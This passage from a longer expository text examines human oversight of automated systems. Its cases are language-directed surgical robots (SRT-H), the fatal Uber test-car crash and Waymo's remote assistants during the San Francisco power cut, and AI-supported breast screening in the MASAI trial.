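Surgery is another job in which a cut is permanent, and most surgical robots leave every movement to a person. With the da Vinci, the most widely used model, the surgeon sits at a console, watches video from an endoscope (a camera on a tube inside the body) and moves two handles. The instruments copy the surgeon's hand movements and stay still otherwise. Surgeons used the da Vinci for about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

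Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team led from Johns Hopkins University, connected the same type of robot, a research version of the da Vinci, to two AI models. In their *Science Robotics* paper, *SRT-H*, the models carried out part of a gallbladder removal on pig organs with nobody at the handles. One model passes instructions to the other in English, so a person can read an instruction and replace it by speaking.

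### From a sentence to a movement

The first model is a planner. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, it processes the five most recent endoscope images every three seconds. Each time, it produces the next step (such as "place second clip on left tube"), a correction (such as "move right arm to the right"), and a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs the correction now.

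The second model receives the step if the flag is off and the correction if it is on. It combines this sentence with images from the endoscope and from small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of movement. Then the planner processes new images.

Both models learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident operated the robot. They repeated each step many times on the same organ, using clips that did not lock and not fully closing the scissors. In about 5,000 of the demonstrations, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover.

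Staged mistakes include only those people think of, so spoken corrections are used for the others a robot makes. The method comes from *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), in which a person watched a robot and spoke up when it went wrong. The researchers saved these corrections and trained the planner further on them, so that it would issue them by itself. Before this extra training, the planner rarely produced corrections, even though its original data contained them. SRT-H also needed voice commands at first and later worked without them, according to *How a Robot Performed Surgery Without Human Assistance* (2025). As a robot learns from these corrections, its supervisor gets fewer chances to practise making them, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

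### One clip and two tubes

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to cut two tubes: the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery. The surgeon closes each with three clips before cutting it. The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows a run in which the clip applier moved to clip both tubes at once and the planner corrected it.

Given the instruction "place first clip on left tube", the applier might move in with both tubes between its open jaws. Closing them would squeeze the duct and the artery together in one clip. The planner processes the new images, switches the flag on and issues "move the right gripper closer to me". The second model, which now receives only this sentence, pulls the applier back. The next correction might be "move right arm to the left", which shifts the jaws until only the left tube will fit between them. The planner then switches the flag off and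 returns to the original instruction, and the applier moves in again and closes. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on testing such robots in simulation, counts the step as a success only if the clip stays on the tube when the jaws reopen, the arm withdraws, and the other arm slackens its pull on the gallbladder.

If the planner had missed the mistake, a surgeon could have spoken the same sentences before the jaws closed, but only if they were looking at the picture. In this example, the instruction was right from the beginning and only the movement was wrong, so someone who checked the words alone would have approved a clip across both tubes.

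### Eight gallbladders

The researchers tested SRT-H on eight pig gallbladders it had not encountered in training. They divided the work into 17 tasks, in which the robot grasped the gallbladder, then placed three clips on each tube and cut it, returning to its starting position after every clip and cut. It completed every task on all eight organs, correcting itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Each procedure took just over five minutes, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots could start performing surgeries on humans within 10 years*, which cited *The Guardian*. People loaded the clips and changed the tools.

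In a preliminary comparison, the robot made shorter and smoother movements than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer. The instruments in that comparison only imitated clipping and cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs.

Eight successes out of eight rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 31%. Long procedures are also unforgiving, because each step has to work. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes all 17 in only

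0.99¹⁷ ≈ 84%

of operations. To reach 99% for the whole sequence, it would need about 99.94% per step.

This makes the ability to recover from mistakes more valuable than a slightly better planner. SRT-H's planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but it picked the right correction, out of 18 possible kinds, only 70% of the time. It produces about 100 sets of instructions in five minutes, so about five would have the wrong flag. The robot can usually recover because most wrong movements last a few seconds and the planner can then choose again, but it can't undo cutting the wrong tube.

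Working on removed organs was also easier than operating on a patient. A person had to separate the two tubes from the surrounding tissue before the robot could start. The team excluded about 10% of organs from the training data because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. Daniel Herron, a surgeon at Mount Sinai who wasn't involved in the study, pointed out that an organ outside the body doesn't bleed or move with the patient's heartbeat and breathing. In an operation, smoke from instruments that burn tissue can also block the view. The robot still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood, but the dye didn't keep flowing as blood does from a torn vessel.

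Nobody corrected the robot during the eight tests, so the tests are good evidence that it can do this part of the job alone under favourable conditions. They did not measure whether a surgeon would notice a mistake and correct it in time.

### What a supervisor can do with words

A surgeon can understand an instruction in words before the robot finishes the movement. If one model had produced the movements directly from the pictures, the surgeon would have had to guess from the applier's motion which tube it was heading for. Making the plan readable does not seem to reduce performance. In *Yell At Your Robot*, replacing the sentences with arbitrary codes made the robot perform worse.

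Robots can also learn efficiently from verbal corrections. *RT-H* (2024) tested a robot on tasks such as closing a pistachio jar, and 30 corrected attempts per task raised its average success rate from 40% to 63%. The robot improved faster from verbal corrections than from a person steering it by remote control. Corrections don't have to be precise, because the robot often needs only a nudge into a position from which it can finish alone. In two examples in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026), the correction acted on the robot for half a second or less.

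The same paper shows that a correction can do harm. If p is the share of attempts that would fail without it, ρ the chance that the correction rescues a failing attempt, and β the chance that it ruins a good one, the change in the success rate is

pρ − (1 − p)β.

Suppose a spoken correction rescues 40% of the attempts that would have failed (ρ) and spoils 5% of those that would have succeeded (β). It then raises the success rate of a robot that fails half the time by 17.5 percentage points, but lowers that of a robot that fails 5% of the time by 2.75 points. These figures are for a correction given on every attempt, whereas a surgeon would speak only when something looked wrong. But a surgeon supervising a good robot still has to be good at telling a real mistake from an unfamiliar but harmless movement.

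Speech is also slow. If a surgeon takes half a second to react and one and a half seconds to say "move right arm to the right", an instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 20 millimetres in that time, several times the width of a cystic duct. An emergency stop should therefore be on a pedal or a button. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026) reports that a spoken "stop" worked in all ten trials of a robot that holds the endoscope, but the software had to transcribe the word before the robot could respond.

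That robot carried out "level horizon" in only half of its trials. The inside of a body has no horizon, and the images gave the software no clear reference for which way was up. An instruction may be clear to the surgeon even when the model can't connect it to anything in the image.

A clear instruction can also leave out which structure the surgeon means. SRT-H's instructions refer to the "left tube" and the "right tube", which are usually the duct and the artery. If a patient's duct and artery are the other way round, the robot could follow "cut left tube" correctly and still cut something the surgeon didn't expect. A surgeon would want the plan to name the structure, which the robot would then have to identify correctly.

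Sometimes the description doesn't match the movement. In *RT-H*, persistent errors in the descriptions caused the model that produced the movements to move the robot back and forth or do the wrong thing. The surgeon may also ask for a movement that this second model has never learned to make. Repeating the sentence won't help then, so the surgeon needs to be able to take the handles.

Pointing is better than speaking for choosing a place. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), the surgeon pointed an instrument at a piece of bowel and a robot assistant grasped it. It held the bowel until the surgeon had taken the other end, then pulled it straight and kept it under tension. The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts on an artificial abdomen and in 80% of attempts on pig bowel outside the body. Two general-purpose robot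 models that the researchers trained on the same task never completed it, and one made dangerous movements towards the tissue.

### Living animals

Learned systems have also worked inside living animals. Yee and colleagues cite an earlier team that trained a robot in simulation and then had it do three assisting tasks in a live animal: holding tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. In 2026, Yee and colleagues attempted a larger part of an operation. They trained a model on 849 demonstrations from four live rabbits, then tried to use it to remove the appendix from four others. It completed three of the operations, and a safeguard that limits the robot's joints stopped the fourth.

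The robot built by Yee and colleagues was supposed to identify the current phase of the operation automatically, much as SRT-H's planner does. That part of the software failed with the endoscope used in the live operations, so the surgeon selected each phase by pressing a key. A keypress is faster and less ambiguous than a sentence, but the surgeon could choose only among four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut, and cutting. The robot could not switch on the electric current that cuts tissue unless five conditions held, including that the cutting instrument's jaw was closed and the operator had released an interlock. The operator was therefore on the loop for most movements but in the loop for cutting, which is irreversible. SRT-H could use the same arrangement for its six clips and two cuts, since little is lost if an instrument waits a few seconds with its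 jaws open around a tube.

Holding the camera is easier to hand over, because a bad view can be corrected. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* reports live trials in which software controlled the camera for entire operations. The view was consistently better than with a human assistant, and workload was lower.

Some headlines overstate how autonomous the robots were. In *World First*, Cockerill (2026) reported that surgeons remotely operated the humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs in July 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI.

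### Levels of autonomy and responsibility

Surgeons and engineers describe these differences with their own scale, which has fewer levels than Sheridan and Verplank's ten. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) applied it to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared for sale. They placed 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

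| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Copies the surgeon's movements | Controls it continuously | da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out programmed actions for one task | Sets the task and supervises | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Makes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out | Reviews the plan, watches and can intervene | TSolution One, which mills bone |
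| 4. High autonomy | Performs a whole procedure | Intervenes rarely | None cleared |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without human involvement | Nothing | None cleared |

The boundaries between levels are disputed. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article, puts bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4 because the machine alters tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. SRT-H is also hard to place because it chooses its own next step, which goes beyond the programmed actions of level 2, but performs only one part of an operation that people have prepared.

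Legal responsibility has changed much less than the technology. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, in its view, the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments and is therefore entirely responsible for safety. Lee and colleagues argue that this description no longer fits every cleared robot. At levels 2 and 3 the surgeon is still responsible, because they review the automated actions and decide which ones the robot will execute. Nobody has settled who would be responsible at levels 4 and 5. Such robots might need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest procedure, and regulators and medical societies would have to decide whether a machine that makes its own decisions is practising medicine.

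Two proposals would make the division of duties clearer before an operation starts. Lee and colleagues want separate standards for each level. *The robotic PIANO*, an October 2026 review, recommends that every automated function come with a statement of the conditions it can handle, how it hands over control, who may override it and who is accountable for supervising it.

It is reasonable to hold the surgeon responsible for a bone-milling robot because the surgeon can study its plan before the first cut. SRT-H plans during the operation, so a surgeon responsible for each instruction would have about three seconds to read it, compare it with the picture, and raise any objection.

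## Driverless taxis and the people who assist them remotely

A person who supervises a self-driving car can have as little time to react as that surgeon. Uber and Waymo have dealt with this in opposite ways. Uber put a person in the driving seat of its test cars and relied on them to step in during an emergency. Waymo leaves emergencies to the software, while its staff answer queries sent by cars that may be thousands of miles away.

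### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo, was running Uber's experimental driving software with a safety driver behind the wheel. The driver was on the loop, since the car would keep going if she did nothing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the last seconds before the crash in detail.

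| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
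| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

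They had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and needlessly. During that second, the software could check the danger and the safety driver could take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. According to police estimates of the car's braking on that road, one second of full braking would have slowed it by about 20 mph.

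Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar and the radar in Uber's system might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with the emergency braking on and the sensors working perfectly. The simulated car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. The task was therefore possible, but people are poorly suited to it, for the reasons Bainbridge gave about monitoring machines that rarely fail. This driver had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, and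 Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

The NTSB, which determines causes but does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor both the road and the software. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs. Uber had removed safeguards until safety depended almost entirely on one person's attention. It had cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely watched the recordings from the camera that filmed the driver.

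When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also gradually removed the delay before braking.

### Advice instead of steering

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and nobody monitors them continuously from a remote location. In February 2026, the company explained its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about theirs.

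When a Waymo car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, which Waymo's system passes to an available assistant with the right certification. According to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*, the assistant receives live and recorded camera views and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors detect. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether the car is clean or a passenger is still inside. For others, the assistant may suggest a path around an obstacle. The car gets an answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the assistant is then available to any other car.

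The car keeps control of steering and braking throughout. It usually resolves the question itself before the assistant replies, and it can reject the advice or delay acting on it. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the route.

Waymo chose to have remote staff advise its cars rather than drive them because delay matters less for advice. The delay is typically about 150 milliseconds each way to its American centres and 250 to its centres in the Philippines. If a remote driver in the Philippines took half a second to react to a hazard, a car moving at 45 mph would travel about 20 metres before it started to brake. An assistant who says which side of a parked lorry to pass can be a second late without causing a crash, as long as the car itself detects cyclists. One assistant can also serve many cars, whereas a remote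 driver can handle only one at a time.

At some companies, remote staff can drive a car in limited cases as well as advise it. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla told the senator that its operators may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, allows no remote driving. If nobody responds to a request from one of its trucks, the software is supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway.

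### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Waymo said in its letter that it had over 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. Only American staff handle the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and talking to the police.

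Some critics suspect that remote assistants quietly do much of the driving. Waymo has too few on duty for that, though they could still be answering a question or two on every ride. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff intervene, and questions how autonomous the cars are. Waymo regards the frequency as a trade secret, but its other figures limit how much help the assistants can give. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide at most 11,760 hours of work a week, or less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. The cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, which takes 200,000 hours at an assumed average of 20 mph.

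Markey's office also objected that Waymo alone uses assistants overseas, and that they need only a driving licence from the country where they work. It argued that distance increases delay and that people who influence American traffic should have passed an American test. Waymo replied that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and that it trains its overseas staff in American road rules and checks their driving records. The extra tenth of a second matters little when a person takes several seconds to answer. The objection about licences is stronger, because an assistant sometimes has to apply the rules of the road to an unfamiliar scene.

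The best-documented wrong answer came from a remote assistant in Michigan. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update the previous month, after earlier reports of cars passing school buses.

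The senator's office took the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. More specifically, it shows that a car has little evidence with which to check an assistant's answer when its software requests a fact it could not confidently determine. If an assistant instead suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors provide independent evidence against it. In this incident, the software correctly stopped the car but then relied too much on the assistant's answer. Designers could limit this reliance by having the car stay put if its sensors still detect flashing lights, or by sending the question to a second assistant when a wrong "no" could endanger a child.

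### The evening the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they first request a remote assistant's confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

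According to Waymo's filing (2026) with the California Public Utilities Commission, the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 3 pm Waymo began to call cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal and answers came late, so some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot.

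Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of late answers. In its summary, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars.

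The city's emergency services had trouble reaching anyone who could move the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire, and firefighters had to move a third near the burning substation. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

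The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It warned that its records were incomplete because staff were busy with the emergency, and that it could not always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Waiting for an answer is cautious when one car does it at a quiet junction, but much less safe when dozens do it at once on streets that ambulances need. TEPCO could leave its device idle inside the reactor for weeks, but a car that stops in traffic obstructs other vehicles. A commentary from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. This is difficult when each request concerns only one car.

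### One assistant and forty cars

The same number of remote assistants can be ample on one day and far too few on another, as a simple calculation shows. The calculation assumes that one assistant serves 40 cars, which is close to Waymo's overall ratio. The other numbers are invented because Waymo doesn't publish the real ones.

On an ordinary day, each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 20 seconds. The assistant has 800 seconds of work an hour and is busy for a share ρ = 22% of the time. If the requests come at random and vary in length, the average wait before the assistant turns to a request is

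20 seconds × ρ / (1 − ρ) ≈ 6 seconds.

Then the lights fail, and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving. If none of them had to wait, the 40 cars would send 480 requests an hour, but the assistant can answer only 180. In the first minute, eight requests arrive and the assistant answers three. A car with six others ahead of it in the queue waits two minutes.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. The 40 cars then share 180 answers an hour, so each car gets one every 13 minutes and 20 seconds. It drives for five of those minutes and waits at a junction for the rest. At any moment, about 25 of the 40 cars are waiting.

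In general, if each car sends r requests an hour and each answer takes s hours, the assistant can keep up with at most

1 / (r × s)

cars. In this example, the limit is 180 cars on an ordinary day and 15 during the power cut. The assistant is just as skilled and attentive in both cases, so better training would hardly help. Answering faster might, but a long queue also tempts people to confirm without looking, as they do when software asks for approval again and again.

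Sharing assistants among cities helps as long as the cars' problems are unrelated, because when Phoenix is busy, another city is usually quiet. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If all 829 cars had been on the road together and requested help at the invented rate, they would have needed about 55 assistants, most of the 70 or so that Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

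Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Management could have suspended the service earlier. But the rule that cars wait for confirmation was part of the system's design, and Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced these checks during its early deployment and had to adapt them to a larger fleet.

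Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces r, the only number in the formula that a company can change quickly for a whole city. Waymo made the service more reliable by having people check fewer crossings, which was probably right for dark traffic lights because the cars had already driven through thousands of them.

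A blackout setting won't help much in an emergency that raises different questions, such as an earthquake that damages roads and phone networks. SFMTA therefore wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It said dispatchers had already struggled to get help from the hotline during an emergency in June 2025. Missy Cummings of George Mason University, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that the power cut showed the need to regulate remote assistance. Waymo told the state commission that the event raised no safety issues for the commission's new rules to address, which is hard to accept after an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo is still expanding, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported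 in August that its cars, by then in 15 US cities, kept meeting situations they had no set response for.

### What the crash figures leave out

Despite these failures, Waymo's crash record is good. The company told Congress in February 2026 that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, but a difference this large is strong evidence that a car with no safety driver ready to take the wheel can drive more safely than most people.

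The figure provides little information about the assistants, because avoiding collisions is not their job. For example, near a school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan called the emergency number afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

The assistants' mistakes may not show up in crash statistics. Neither the car that passed the school bus nor the one that held up the ambulance hit anyone. To judge how well the assistants do their job, regulators would need to know how often cars ask for help, how long they wait for it, and how often the assistants' answers are wrong. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and speed but has not published the results. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised for the disruption but, according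 to SFCTA, declined to say how many assistants it has per car or how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic.

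## Cancer screening: AI sorts the images and doctors decide

A tumour that doctors miss during screening usually causes symptoms or shows up at a later examination, so researchers can count these misses, unlike the mistakes of Waymo's assistants. They can therefore test whether screening works better with AI, and in Sweden they have done so with more than 100,000 women. A smaller study in Poland looked at how well doctors detect disease without AI once they are used to working with it, and its results were less encouraging.

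### One radiologist or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Two radiologists normally read each examination, and a woman whose images look suspicious is recalled for further tests. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned women at four sites in south-west Sweden to this double reading or to reading with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the women notice no difference, because the AI is used only after the images have been taken.

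The software, called Transpara, scores each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marks suspicious areas in the images, and the radiologists decide whether to recall the woman.

Doctors decide which women to recall, but nobody approves the software's scores. If the software gives a mammogram a 4, no second radiologist will read it. People chose the cut-off in advance, but the software's score determines how much human attention each woman's images receive.

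This sorting accounts for nearly all the time saved. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90% of the examinations went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, 100 examinations require 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings, instead of the 200 required when every examination has two readers. That is a reduction of 45%, close to the 44% found in the trial.

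### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet*. The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers excluded 19 from the analysis. The detection and workload figures come from earlier analyses, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents them alongside the final results.

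| Measure | Meaning | AI with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancer rate | Cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
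| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who rightly got no recall | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Workload | Number of readings by radiologists | 44% lower | |

The researchers had agreed to judge the method by the interval cancer rate, the trial's primary outcome. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning that it tested whether the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just below 1.20, so screening with AI met the non-inferiority criterion.

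News reports described the 0.88 as "12% fewer" interval cancers. The count was 12% lower, at 82 with AI and 93 without, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance. An expert panel made the same point in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial does firmly show that radiologists can do 44% fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, which is already valuable where radiologists are scarce.

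The evidence for better detection is stronger. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, and the confidence interval, from 9% to 51%, excludes zero. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, in groups of almost the same size. That is 76 more cancers found with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Taken at face value, these counts mean that about 65 of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years.

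Some of those 65 were probably dangerous tumours that the next screening round would have found at a later stage. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have harmed the woman, so she goes through treatment and worry without any benefit. The expert panel thought the benefit was real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three main analyses included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

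The same doubt applies to sensitivity, which can improve without any reduction in interval cancers. If AI had found the 76 extra cancers and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338/431). Reassuringly, the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis.

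MASAI compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. It did not test AI alone, and Gommers has said that the results don't support replacing radiologists. It also did not test a failing AI, such as one whose scores became unreliable after a clinic bought new X-ray machines. The trial used one AI system, one type of mammography device and fairly experienced radiologists. The software both sorted the images and marked them, so the results can't show how much each function contributed.

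Less rigorous studies in other countries have found similar results. In Denmark's national programme, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, while reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomised women, so differences between the groups or periods may explain part of the gain.

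### Where the second reading is worth most

An example shows why little is lost by giving up most second readings. Suppose 8 in 1,000 women have a cancer, about the rate in MASAI's AI group, and the highest-scoring tenth of examinations contains 80% of these cancers (an invented figure). The 100 highest-scoring examinations then contain 6.4 cancers, or about one in 16, and the other 900 contain 1.6, or about one in 560. A second reading in the high-scoring group is therefore 36 times as likely to be for a woman with cancer.

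Suppose also that the first radiologist misses 30% of cancers and a second would catch a third of those misses. Without a second reading of the 900 low-scoring examinations, the programme loses

1.6 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.16

cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 6,250 women screened. The software's marks have to help radiologists find only slightly more than that for the programme to come out ahead. This is the same method as picking out the riskiest actions of an AI tool for a person to check, except that in MASAI a doctor still looked at everything else once.

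Sorting makes it harder for that doctor to stay alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists already read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no cancer. In the example, a radiologist reading only low-scoring examinations would see one cancer in every 560 instead of one in every 125, and would know that the software had rated each examination unlikely to show cancer and that no colleague would check it. Mixing high and low scores in each session and hiding the score until the radiologist has formed an opinion might help, though MASAI did not compare such arrangements.

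Another way to use AI leaves the doctors' judgment independent. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI served as a third reader. If its risk score exceeded a set limit, radiologists discussed the examination even when neither reader had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional reading. Two radiologists must still read every mammogram, so a clinic short of radiologists gains less from this approach.

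Mammography suits this kind of collaboration unusually well. The task is always the same, and researchers can measure error rates on thousands of past cases before a programme starts. Doctors don't have to review an image immediately, whereas a robotaxi at a junction needs a quick decision. A radiologist can check a mark made by the AI by looking at one spot on the image. Sánchez argues that this is much easier than checking an AI diagnosis written in fluent prose. A needless recall causes anxiety and extra tests, but doctors can correct the mistake.

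Most importantly, the programme eventually finds out which cancers it missed, though this is slow because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. If the software started to miss cancers, thousands of women would receive normal results before the count of interval cancers revealed the fault. A sudden change in the scores or the recall rate would be an earlier warning. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, has said that many Swedish regions have begun to use the AI and that it takes little more than adding software to existing systems. She also wants programmes to monitor their AI continuously, which will probably be more work than installing it.

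### Polish doctors on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI detection software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In a review of 20 randomised trials, AI raised this rate by 8.1 percentage points.

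Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who use such software perform when it is off. Four Polish centres had introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial in which a processor switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software.

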